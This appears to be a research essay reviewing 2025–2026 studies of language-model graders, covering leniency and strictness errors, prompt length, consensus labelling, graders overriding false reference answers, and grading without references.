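*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) repeats this kind of test with current models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 text-only, non-multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark covering many subjects. Each grader received the question, the reference answer and Gemini's answer, and returned "true" or "false".

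Ten models graded answers, each with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 combinations and 36,000 verdicts. The short prompt, which the paper calls "Base", contains a minimal instruction. The medium prompt adds more detailed instructions and four graded examples. The long prompt has a list of principles, a five-step procedure and fourteen examples.

The graders were right 96.5% of the time on average, and accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% across the 60 combinations. Reasoning effort made almost no difference. The graders made 623 errors in 18,000 verdicts at the default, medium setting and 644 at the low setting. The leniency share was 69.2% at the medium setting and 66.9% at the low one.

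Error counts for individual models changed more, in both directions. GPT-5.6 Terra's errors rose from 70 to 88 at low effort, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 70 to 59. About 2% of verdicts changed with the effort setting, and some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

Low effort is probably enough because the grader has a reference answer to compare against. Solving one of these problems can take a long derivation, but checking whether two final answers match usually takes a few steps. A model at low effort still reasons, so the result doesn't show that a grader could do without reasoning.

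### More errors and a less biased score

The three prompts produced similar accuracy, with 96.6% for the short one, 96.8% for the medium one and 96.0% for the long one. The leniency share changed far more, from 81.3% with the short prompt to 73.3% with the medium one and 52.4% with the long one.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff don't calculate how these shares affect a model's score, but the effect follows from their figures. Each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts (600 answers × ten models × two effort levels). The short prompt led to 406 errors, of which 330 (81.3%) were lenient and 76 were strict. The graders therefore accepted a net 254 too many answers, which inflates the measured score by 254/12,000, or 2.1 percentage points. The table shows the same calculation for all three prompts.

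| Prompt | Errors | Lenient | Strict | Leniency share | Effect on measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 406 | 330 | 76 | 81.3% | +2.1 points |
| Medium | 386 | 283 | 103 | 73.3% | +1.5 points |
| Long | 475 | 249 | 226 | 52.4% | +0.2 points |

The long prompt produced the most errors, but its average score was the least biased because its lenient and strict errors nearly cancelled out. It reduced lenient errors by about a quarter and tripled strict ones. The increase in strict errors accounts for most of the fall in the leniency share.

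This cancellation depends on how many of the answers are correct. Suppose half of Gemini's 600 answers were correct. The short prompt's lenient rate would then be 5.5% and its strict rate 1.3%, and the long prompt's rates would be 4.1% and 3.8%. If the same rates held for weaker and stronger models, their measured scores would be off by these amounts:

| True accuracy of the model under test | Short prompt | Long prompt |
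|---|---|---|
| 20% | +4.1 points | +2.6 points |
| 50% | +2.1 points | +0.2 points |
| 80% | +0.1 points | −2.2 points |

In this example, the short prompt's errors cancel out for the strong model. A researcher who picked the long prompt because it was unbiased on one model's answers would understate the accuracy of a better model.

### Why the long prompt made graders stricter

The long prompt is also stricter. It tells the grader to compare the final answer with the reference and then check that the reasoning is sound. One critical error makes the whole response false, "even if the final answer looks plausible". A grader that follows this rule will reject a correct final answer with a flawed derivation, so it applies a third standard, different from both reference agreement and factual correctness.

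The pattern of errors fits this explanation. The long prompt led to 150 more strict errors than the short one, and 125 of the additional errors were on answers that the graders otherwise judged almost unanimously. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, which may have applied the rule most literally, made more than half of the long prompt's strict errors on those answers.

The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a prompt's length from the effect of its instructions. A long prompt that listed acceptable variations could well make graders more lenient. In the earlier panel experiments, changing only the wording of the prompt also changed GPT-4's agreement with people.

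### The choice of model matters most

The average for the long prompt is near zero, but individual graders differ widely. The table shows the same calculation for each model, based on 1,200 verdicts per prompt. The last three columns show how many points too high or too low the measured score would be.

| Grader | Errors, all prompts | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 214 | +6.0 | +5.9 | +4.9 |
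| GLM-5.3 | 121 | +3.2 | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 108 | +2.0 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 105 | +2.0 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | +1.9 | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 133 | +1.8 | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 133 | +1.3 | +1.3 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 129 | +1.3 | +0.2 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 158 | +1.1 | −0.6 | −2.8 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 74 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −1.8 |

With the short prompt, every grader gave too high a score. With the long one, some graders scored too high and others too low. GPT-5.5's errors cancelled exactly, but few other graders came that close, and most research uses only one. Ignoring the sign, the average distortion per grader was smallest with the medium prompt, at 1.6 points. The long prompt, at 1.8 points, was only slightly better than the short one, at 2.1.

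The long prompt also widened the disagreement between graders. Two researchers marking the same answers, one with Gemini 3.7 Flash and the other with GPT-5.6 Terra, would report scores nearly 8 points apart using the long prompt and about 5 points apart using the short one.

Gemini 3.7 Flash stands out in every column. Of its 214 errors, 208 were lenient. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that it may have favoured the answers because another Gemini model wrote them. They had no answers from other developers' models, so the grader may be lenient with answers from any model.

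The most accurate grader was gpt-oss 120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which graded 97.9% of answers correctly. OpenAI's newer models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra reached 97.0% and 95.6%.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts, cheaper models and low reasoning effort. They also recommend combining two or three models by averaging their scores or taking a majority vote. The advice on reasoning effort follows from their results, but the advice on prompts is harder to defend if the goal is an accurate score, because the minimal prompt inflated Gemini's score the most.

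The study tested combinations of graders only on a separate task, rating sentences for sentiment and toxicity. Averaging the ratings of three different models cut the typical bias on that task by 35–37%. Voting would probably help less with grading correctness under the short prompt, because all ten models erred in the same direction.

### Labels that came from the graders

The study's main weakness is that most of its correct labels came from the same 60 combinations it was evaluating. If at least 90% of them gave the same verdict on an answer, that verdict became the label. All 60 agreed on 429 answers, and at least 54 agreed on another 124. Vaugrante and Hagendorff labelled only the remaining 47 by hand.

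The consensus labels therefore can't reveal a mistake that all the graders share. If every grader accepts a formula that looks equivalent to the reference but isn't, the formula is labeled "correct" and every grader is scored as right. Kohli's nine models, which had no reference answers, sometimes made such unanimous mistakes. References should make them rarer, but their frequency among these 553 consensus labels is unknown. Each one would lower the true average accuracy by about 0.17 percentage points. If 2% of the labels were wrong, the average would be roughly 94.7% instead of 96.5%.

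The method also guarantees the graders an average accuracy of at least 90%, whatever the 47 hand labels were. It counts the graders as right on all 429 unanimous answers and at least 90% of the time on the next 124.

This method also penalizes a grader for noticing a flaw that the others miss. If DeepSeek V4 Pro alone rejected an answer for a good reason, the study would count that as a strict error. Some of the strictness attributed to the long prompt may come from such justified rejections.

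The comparison between prompts is more reliable. Replacing the short prompt with the long one changed 2.5% of verdicts from "correct" to "incorrect" and 0.6% in the other direction. That lowers the measured score by 1.9 points whatever the true labels are.

Judging which of the two scores is closer to the truth does depend on the labels, mostly those that people assigned. The 47 answers that people labeled are 8% of the set but account for 1,004 of the 1,267 errors and nearly all of the short prompt's net inflation. If about 13 of the 600 labels changed from "incorrect" to "correct", the inflation would disappear and the long prompt would be the biased one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that the consensus labels weaken their findings on accuracy.

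### Recent checks against people

Independent human labels avoid this problem, but few researchers collect them. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a survey of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a language-model grader explicitly checked it against human judgments.

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) studied how to detect invented answers, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade each answer as correct or incorrect against its reference. To check these labels, two people marked 400 short answers from five datasets in mathematics, factual questions and reading comprehension, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader agreed with one annotator on 98.8% of answers (kappa 0.97) and with the other on 96.2% (0.93). The annotators agreed with each other on 97.5% (0.95), so the grader agreed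 with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other.

The sample contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, which raises kappa. If 90% of the answers had been correct, the same error rates that gave a kappa of 0.93 would have given a kappa of about 0.82.

Half of the 400 answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also the grader, and half from GPT-4o. Agreement was equally high for both, so Chauhan and colleagues found no sign that the grader favoured its own answers. This makes it less likely that Gemini models generally favour their own answers, but Gemini 3.7 Flash could still do so on harder questions, where the correct grade is less certain.

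LLM grading did much worse in a check on longer answers about law. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (*Beyond Case Law*, 2026) collected questions about fire-safety rules that the public had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, and used the agency's official replies as references. GPT-4o graded the answers, and two of the researchers marked a set of GPT-4o's own answers for comparison. The table gives each outcome as a share of all the answers.

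| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% |

GPT-4o agreed with the human grades on 88.3% of answers overall, a kappa of about 0.74, compared with 0.88 between the two people. It rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted 3% of the wrong ones, so its leniency share was only 8%. Although GPT-4o was grading its own answers, it gave them a score of 62.1%, almost 10 points below the 72.0% that people gave.

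The prompt partly explains this. The grader had to judge whether an answer was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official reply, so a true but brief answer could fail. Chae and colleagues also found that the grader penalised answers for giving more specific detail than a concise official reply. The human graders accepted correct answers that differed from the official reply in these ways.

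GPT-4o's reported score was 59.0% when it received all the relevant legal texts. Correcting for the grader's two error rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula raises the score to about 68%. This correction applies only to GPT-4o, because the grader may have different error rates on other models' answers.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested far more graders, comparing 54 models with three trained annotators on 1,994 answers from six datasets, which ranged from reading comprehension to questions about company documents. Both the annotators and the models compared each answer with a reference and could give partial credit. Each model marked every answer twice, with the order of the reference and the answer swapped, and the researchers averaged the two marks.

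Han and colleagues first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 graders passed. Correlation alone is a weak test because it ignores consistent harshness or leniency. In their example, a grader that marks every answer about 0.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 1 could still have a correlation of 0.95 with people, but its kappa would be only 0.45.

They therefore also compared each grader's kappa with the average kappa between pairs of annotators, 0.801. Twenty-three graders fell within the normal human range, and four agreed with the annotators more closely than the annotators usually agreed with one another. The boundaries between these groups are rough because the human range comes from only three pairs of annotators.

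Larger models were not always better graders. Llama-3.1 70B had a kappa of 0.798, while the 405B version had 0.790. Gemma 3 27B reached 0.812, just below Mixtral 8x22B, which had the highest kappa (0.813) but had also written some of the answers. Most of the models in the top group are now old, and many are small enough for a university to run itself. For ordinary comparison with a reference answer, a researcher may gain more from checking a modest grader on a few hundred answers than from paying for the largest one available.

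### Correct answers with errors added step by step

Researchers can also test a grader without human verdicts by adding known errors to correct answers. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, September 2026) started with 100 paragraph-length reference answers from Natural Questions. A language model paraphrased each answer and then introduced false details in four steps, giving five versions of each, from fully correct to badly wrong. A good grader should score each version lower than the one before.

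To check the damaged versions, two evaluators compared them with versions an expert wrote for 20 of the questions. Most comparisons ended in a tie, but the evaluators agreed little more than expected by chance.

Gharsallah and colleagues compared two kinds of grader. The first reads the whole answer and the reference and scores the answer with a single prompt. The second is a pipeline that splits both texts into claims. It checks which claims in the answer the reference supports and which claims in the reference the answer covers, then combines the two proportions into an F1 score.

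Kendall's tau measures how closely the scores followed the damage, and here it would be −1 if a grader always ranked the five versions correctly. The six single-prompt graders ranged from −0.70 to −0.86, and the three pipelines from −0.94 to −0.96. The fairest comparison is between two uses of Llama 3.3 70B, which scored −0.86 with a single prompt and −0.94 when it split the texts into claims for a small classifier to check. If there were no tied scores, those values would correspond to ordering 93% and 97% of the pairs correctly.

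The experiments come from a 2025 workshop paper, and newer models might narrow the gap. The test also measures something other than whether an answer to a question is correct. In one example, the question is which country the United States won its independence from. The first three damaged versions of the answer change dates and other details but still say that the colonies were no longer under British rule, while the last says "Spanish". A grader asked whether the answer names the right country should accept the original and the first three damaged versions and reject the last, but this test would mark the grader down for ignoring the other errors. Splitting an answer into claims is useful when every detail matters, but it helps little when the whole answer is a single name.

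## Graders that reject a reference they disagree with

A grader using the SimpleQA prompt is supposed to compare the candidate with the reference, but its parametric knowledge sometimes contradicts the reference. In the tie-breaking experiments, Mistral 7B rejected an answer identical to the reference because, according to its parametric knowledge, a different German minister had signed the Treaty of Versailles.

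In a controlled test published in January 2026, researchers replaced true references with false ones and checked whether graders still compared the candidate answer with the reference they were given. GPT-4o's grading accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%.

### Four pairings from one question

One question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original reference is the correct answer, Gianluigi Buffon, and the swapped reference is a false one, such as Jens Lehmann, who kept goal for Germany. Each reference has a matching candidate answer, so there are four pairings of reference and candidate. The prompt alone determines the right verdict for each pairing.

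| Reference | Candidate | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon (original) | Buffon | Correct |
| Buffon (original) | Lehmann | Incorrect |
| Lehmann (swapped) | Buffon | Incorrect |
| Lehmann (swapped) | Lehmann | Correct |

The first two rows give the grader's accuracy with original references, and the last two give its accuracy with swapped references. The *accuracy gap* is the difference between accuracy with original references and accuracy with swapped ones. A grader that only compares the candidate with the reference should have a gap near zero, since a false name is as easy to match as a true one.

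Suppose a grader always knows the true answer. Its gap then depends on the standard it applies:

| The grader accepts a candidate that matches | Swapped reference, true candidate | Swapped reference, matching candidate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference | Right | Right | 0 |
| Both the reference and its own belief | Right | Wrong | 50 |
| Either the reference or its own belief | Wrong | Right | 50 |
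| Its own belief | Wrong | Wrong | 100 |

A gap of 50 can therefore come from a grader that is too strict or too lenient, and only the separate pairings show which.

The researchers made the false references in several ways. A *random swap* substitutes an unrelated answer of the same type, such as "Joyce John II" for Buffon. For a *plausible swap*, GPT-5 supplies a mistake that a person might make, such as Lehmann. A *type-changing swap* substitutes an answer of a different type, such as "to preserve slavery" for Shere Khan as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*.

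The test used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (Natural Questions without the source passages), SciQ (science questions) and PopQA (questions about both famous and obscure subjects), plus 452 from FreshQA. Thirteen models graded the answers at temperature zero with OpenAI's SimpleQA prompt.

### Size did not help, but reasoning models did better

The table shows results for nine of the thirteen graders on NQ-Open with random swaps. The middle columns give the share of correct verdicts when the reference was false.

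| Grader | True candidate | Matching candidate | Accuracy gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 26.8% | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 72.2% | 57.4% | 30.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 88.7% | 50.6% | 28.9 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 94.5% | 45.3% | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.8% | 50.3% | 27.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 94.9% | 54.1% | 23.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 70.7% | 96.2% | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 83.6% | 98.2% | 7.2 |
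| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 98.7% | 2.8 |

GPT-4o rarely accepted the true answer against a false reference, but it rejected most of the answers that matched that reference too. On SciQ its verdicts were right for 85.5% of the true candidates and 14.0% of the matching ones, which average to the 49.8% above. It behaved much like a grader that requires a candidate to match both the reference and the model's own answer, and so rejects almost every candidate when the two conflict.

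The researchers conclude that even strong graders fail and that the weakness persists at every model size. Their results support the claim about size. Llama-3.1 70B was only about three points better than the 8B version, and Qwen-3-30B was five points worse than Qwen-3-4B. GPT-4o did worse than either of the small models in the table.

The conclusion doesn't fit the reasoning models. Qwen-3-30B's gap was three quarters smaller in the version trained to reason before it answers. GPT-5, also a reasoning model, lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets with random or plausible swaps. Some forms of capability seem to help, though GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in too many ways for a comparison of the two to isolate the cause. The Qwen pairs are better evidence because the models in each pair are the same size and from the same family.

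Reasoning did not fully solve the problem. On SciQ, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B had a gap of 39.1 points, against 44.3 for the ordinary version. It correctly graded 92.7% of the candidates that matched a false reference but only 24.0% of the true ones. It mostly accepted answers that either matched the reference or were true, whereas GPT-4o had required both.

GPT-5 also did worse with type-changing swaps, losing about 12 points on NQ-Open. Some of that loss may come from the three-grade prompt. If the reference is "to preserve slavery" and the candidate is "Shere Khan", a grader might reasonably choose "not attempted" instead of "incorrect". Even with original references, GPT-5 gave the expected verdict on only 78.9% of the type-changed candidates.

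### Plausible false references

Real benchmarks seldom contain references as odd as "Joyce John II". Their errors are more often an outdated figure or the wrong cast member, so plausible swaps are a more realistic test. GPT-4.1 handled these swaps much better. The table shows how often it accepted a candidate answer that matched the false reference.

| Dataset | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
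| NQ-Open | 50.3% | 80.7% |
| SciQ | 32.1% | 76.2% |
| PopQA | 74.2% | 87.9% |
| FreshQA | 53.2% | 90.3% |

The headline drops therefore overstate the effect of an ordinary benchmark error. But GPT-4.1 still rejected almost a quarter of the matching answers on SciQ, even though it only had to notice that the candidate repeated the reference. GPT-5 accepted at least 99.6% of matching answers on every dataset.

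The effect on a benchmark score also depends on how many references are false. Suppose 30 of 1,000 references are false, roughly the share of faulty questions that OpenAI estimated for SimpleQA. Suppose also that a model gives the true answer to 15 of those 30 questions and repeats the false reference on the other 15. A grader that follows the reference accepts the 15 false answers, and one that judges only by truth accepts the 15 true ones. A grader that requires an answer to be true and to match the reference accepts none, and one that accepts an answer meeting either condition accepts all 30. These questions alone could change the model's score by up to three percentage points, depending on the grader.

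### Evidence that the grader's knowledge is the cause

A swapped reference might confuse a grader simply because it makes the prompt odd. To rule this out, the researchers asked each grader the questions, picked out those where its answer differed from the original reference, and used that answer as the swapped reference. For example, one question asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state. The original reference was "separationism", and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism". With these swaps, the gap disappeared, so the graders could follow a swapped reference when it matched their own answer.

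This is the strongest evidence that parametric knowledge is the cause, because the reference still changes but no longer conflicts with the grader's belief. It covers only questions on which the grader disagreed with the dataset, and those may be unusual. Some of their original references may be false or badly worded.

GPT-4o's own answer differed from the original reference on 355 of the 1,000 PopQA questions, yet its grading accuracy with the original references there was about 98%. So graders usually follow a reference even when they disagree with it. They may override it mainly when they are confident it is wrong, which would also explain why a random swap lowers grading accuracy more than a plausible one.

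A second test varied how famous the name in the false reference was. For the question of who played the Elephant Man in the film, the researchers replaced John Hurt with Dwayne Johnson. Elsewhere they used obscure names, such as Jeong Ji-u for the father of the Malaysian politician Ramkarpal Singh. Famous names produced the larger gap for every grader. A model has enough information about Dwayne Johnson to detect that he was not in the film, but little with which to rule out an obscure name. The test covered only questions whose answers were people, 359 from NQ-Open and 585 from PopQA.

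FreshQA labels its questions by how quickly their answers change. The average gap was smaller for fast-changing facts than for stable ones, as one would expect if graders are less confident about facts that may have changed since their training. This is weaker evidence than the other two tests provide, because the two groups of questions may differ in other ways, such as how many have numerical answers.

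An outdated reference can agree with what the grader learned in training. The grader will then confidently reject an answer that gives the current fact, and making it follow the reference more closely would not correct this error.

### Prompts that were meant to restore the reference

The researchers then tried to close the gap with better prompts, but only for GPT-4o. The *direct* prompt told it that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and that it must judge by the reference alone. With chain of thought, GPT-4o wrote up to five short points of reasoning before its verdict. Self-consistency took the majority of five verdicts at temperature 0.6. The table gives the accuracy gap in points with random swaps.

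| Prompt for GPT-4o | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Direct | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Chain of thought | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 35.0 |
| Self-consistency | 38.6 | 47.2 | 30.5 | 33.6 |
| Chain of thought and self-consistency | 42.7 | 65.4 | 16.7 | 39.6 |

The direct prompt was the only one that helped on all four datasets, and it cut the gap by 30% to 40%. It resembles the "don't overthink" prompt that improved GPT-4's agreement with annotators. But the gap on SciQ was still 34 points, which is far too large given that the prompt included an instruction in capital letters to use only the reference.

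Few-shot examples hardly helped, even though they were very explicit. The prompt showed the goalkeeper question three times, with Buffon, Joyce John II and Lehmann in turn as the reference, and each time it marked the answer that matched the reference as correct.

Chain of thought reduced the gap for plausible swaps, but with random swaps it raised the gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2. A gap above 50 means that GPT-4o must have failed to reject many true answers that contradicted the false reference, so it had moved from rejecting everything towards judging by truth. With type-changing swaps, chain of thought raised the gap on all four datasets, and adding self-consistency raised it to 83.8 on NQ-Open.

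To see why, the researchers read 100 cases in which chain of thought had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In every case the written reasoning used outside knowledge. In one, the reference and the candidate both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy. GPT-4o wrote that the candidate repeated the reference's error and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the candidate incorrect. Because the researchers selected cases where the verdict got worse, these cases show how the failure happens but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

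Writing out the steps gives the grader a chance to recall the true answer, which may be harmful when the reference is absurd and the fact is well known. On PopQA, where GPT-4o knew fewer of the answers, chain of thought lowered the gap even with random swaps. This explanation does not easily account for the success of the reasoning models, which also think before they grade. Their training may have made them better at following instructions while they think, but the experiment does not test this.

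Self-consistency alone changed the gap by less than four points in either direction on any dataset. It had little effect because it relies on answers varying between runs, and GPT-4o's belief that Shere Khan is Mowgli's enemy stays the same from run to run.

### Where chain of thought and self-consistency had worked

Earlier evidence had favoured both methods. In *Towards Robust QA Evaluation via Open LLMs*, Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin (2024) wanted a free grader that could run on a single graphics processor. They used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, to grade the same twelve question-answering systems on the same 301 questions as the 2023 study in which people regraded answers to Natural Questions. They compared Zephyr's ranking of the systems with the human ranking using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

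| Set-up for Zephyr-7B | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|
| Instructions only, one verdict | 0.816 |
| Instructions only, majority of three | 0.865 |
| Reasoned examples, one verdict | 0.874 |
| Reasoned examples, majority of three | 0.930 |
| Reasoned examples, majority of nine | 0.938 |

Each method helped on its own, and together they brought Zephyr close to GPT-4 Turbo with examples, at 0.970. The chain-of-thought set-up also included few-shot examples, which the plain one lacked, so the gain can't be credited to reasoning alone. Only twelve systems were ranked, so a few changes in rank account for most of the difference. Generating Zephyr's three responses by random sampling, instead of searching for the most probable ones, lowered the correlation to 0.898.

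The more important difference from the swap experiment is what the grader is asked to judge. Kamalloo and colleagues prompt the grader to use its "internal knowledge" and to accept a candidate that is correct by either that knowledge or the reference. In their main example, the question is who lived in Jamestown before the English arrived, the reference is "Uninhabited", and the candidate is "Virginia Algonquians". The grader accepts the candidate in two of three responses, reasoning that the Algonquians did live there, and rejects it in the third because it contradicts the reference. The candidate is accepted by majority vote, and Kamalloo and colleagues present this as a success.

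The same verdict would have been an error in the swap experiment. The human labels also differ as one would expect, because the 2023 annotators judged whether an answer was true. Reasoning that brings in outside knowledge should move a grader closer to labels like these and further from labels that record agreement with the reference.

The two papers also differ in how often the conflict arises. Most of the 301 questions had correct references, so reasoning mostly helped Zephyr recognise different wordings and levels of detail. Kamalloo and colleagues found that language-model graders made only a limited difference when the reference was false, despite the Jamestown example.

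### Is it wrong to reject an absurd reference?

A person who found "to preserve slavery" in an answer key would assume the key was wrong, so it seems odd to penalise GPT-4o for treating it as wrong too. On this view, the experiment measures how well a grader follows an absurd reference, and a grader that did well on it might be worse at catching real mistakes in a benchmark.

*Locomo-Plus* (2026), a benchmark of how well models remember long conversations, reports a case that supports this view. A model dated an event to a Saturday, which was consistent with the conversation, but the reference gave a weekday that was not. Two human markers followed the reference and marked the answer wrong. The language-model grader checked the conversation, pointed out the inconsistency and accepted the answer. But that grader could see the conversation, so it did not have to rely on knowledge from training.

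But the swap experiment told graders to judge by the reference, and a score is only meaningful if every answer is judged by the same standard. A grader that overrides references it can identify as false will follow those it can't check, so the standard changes from question to question. It will also override some true references, as Mistral did in the Treaty of Versailles example.

GPT-4o's results weaken the objection further. A grader that sensibly ignored a false reference would accept the true answer. On NQ-Open, GPT-4o marked 91.7% of the true answers incorrect because they contradicted the false reference, but it also rejected most of the answers that agreed with that reference. Neither fact-checking nor strict comparison with the reference would produce these verdicts. The objection fits GPT-4o better when it used chain of thought, since its verdicts then moved towards the truth.

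Strict adherence to the reference also causes errors. In tests by Feng and colleagues, reference-based grading made only 5 lenient errors in 624 answers but 66 strict ones, and the strict errors occurred mostly because the references were incomplete. A grader could also report a suspect reference instead of silently accepting or overriding it, but the SimpleQA prompt has no grade for that.

Some researchers deliberately let graders overrule the reference. In *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash grade answers about mobile networks. Their prompt, the opposite of the direct prompt, tells them to judge mainly from their own expertise and to treat the reference only as a guide. This is reasonable if the graders know the subject well, but the scores then measure agreement with the graders' beliefs.

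### Conflicts outside the swap experiment

Graders seem to override ordinary references only rarely. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error, an override. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the dataset took it to mean the actress who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate answer was that the boy and girl in the story have no names. Gemini ignored the reference and accepted this answer, which is defensible because it fits the more natural reading of the question.

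*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) studies questions where a passage contradicts what a model believes. On 50 answers, GPT-4o's verdicts had an average kappa of 0.79 with human markers, who had a kappa of 0.90 with each other. If about half the answers were correct, the gap is only about three verdicts. One disputed question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference was "Yes". The candidate agreed but repeated a doctored passage's advice to polish the tooth with sandpaper and apply motor oil. GPT-4o rejected the answer as dangerous, but a human marker following the instructions would have accepted it.

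Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models may make the problem worse. Their evidence comes from testing GPT-5.2 on answering questions, not on grading. When told to answer only from a passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its own knowledge than if the passage agreed with it. It also had trouble ignoring the passage when told to rely on its own knowledge. Its score fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the passage contradicted that knowledge plausibly, but only to 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible.

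Those figures seem to conflict with GPT-5's near-perfect grading of swapped references. Comparing two short answers may be easier than answering from a passage that contradicts the model's own knowledge. GPT-5's successors could also behave differently from GPT-5, which was the newest of the thirteen graders in the swap experiment. None of these papers tests a 2026 model, such as GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, on swapped references. It is also unclear whether the direct prompt would help any grader other than GPT-4o.

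Researchers can check their own grader with a small test of 100 questions. They write a plausible false reference for each question, then have the grader score both the false answer and the true one against it. A grader that follows the reference should accept the false answer and reject the true one. The error rates on the two kinds of answer show whether the grader is too strict or too lenient when it disagrees with a reference, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

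## Grading without a reference answer: retrieval and abstention

Many questions have no reference answer. For example, people ask a chatbot about last week's news, or an assistant looks up facts that no dataset contains. A grader can then judge only whether an answer is factually correct, not whether it matches a reference.

A grader that relies on parametric knowledge must in effect answer the question itself. A model that believes the capital of Australia is Sydney will answer "Sydney" when tested, and as a grader it will accept "Sydney" and reject "Canberra". Any other model with the same false belief will make the same grading error. A model with no belief about the answer can only judge whether the candidate answer sounds plausible, and language models write plausible answers even when they are wrong.

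### Questions the grader cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how much this matters. They wrote 160 questions about business and finance, with reference answers by human experts, and added questions from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench after correcting its faulty references. People marked 1,200 model answers. Five models then graded answers, both by marking one at a time and by choosing the more correct of two.

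Each grader had also answered the questions itself, so the researchers could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. The table gives the range of Cohen's kappa across the two tasks for three of the graders.

| Grader, and its own answer to the question | No reference | Reference written by the grader | Reference written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, right | 0.46 to 0.78 | 0.52 to 0.86 | 0.59 to 0.92 |
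| GPT-4o, wrong | 0.16 to 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.16 | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, right | 0.61 to 0.79 | 0.54 to 0.86 | 0.73 to 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, wrong | 0.13 to 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.35 | 0.69 to 0.92 |
| Phi-4, right | 0.48 to 0.67 | 0.47 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.91 |
| Phi-4, wrong | −0.08 to 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.02 | 0.56 to 0.75 |

Without a reference, Phi-4 graded no better than chance on questions it had itself answered wrong. Writing its own reference first did not help, because a model that can't answer a question writes a wrong reference for it.

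A human-written reference brought GPT-4o above 0.8 on the questions it had answered wrong, so it had struggled to grade them mainly because it didn't know the answer. Other difficulties, such as longer calculations, might also make these questions harder to grade, but they mattered less. Part of that gain arose because the annotators who produced the labels used the same references, with instructions to follow them even where they spotted an error. A grader that saw the reference was therefore judging by the annotators' standard.

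References that GPT-4o wrote and people then checked worked almost as well as references written by people. Wrong references made graders reject many correct answers, but reference answers to unrelated questions did not. A slightly wrong reference can therefore be worse than none. GPT-4o sometimes gave grades that contradicted a wrong reference, as graders did in the swap experiment in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026).

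On average, the graders accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The difference was especially large when they had no reference or had written it themselves, and a human-written reference reduced it. Badshah and Sajjad had similarly found that the models in their three-model panel, when given a reference, graded accurately even on questions they had answered wrongly.

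Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same leniency in three languages. They first tested each grader's knowledge of the task, then added the reference to its prompt in different positions. Without a reference, the graders accepted too many wrong answers. In the most extreme setting, adding one changed 85% of verdicts. People who marked a subset of the answers generally agreed with the changed verdicts.

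### What seeing the correct answer changes

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters grade answers to 1,500 questions from TruthfulQA, MMLU-Pro and the science benchmark ARC-Challenge. For each question, the models rated the correct option and one wrong option on a scale of 1 to 5, once with the correct answer in the prompt and once without it.

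| | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of right answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Mean rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Right answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |

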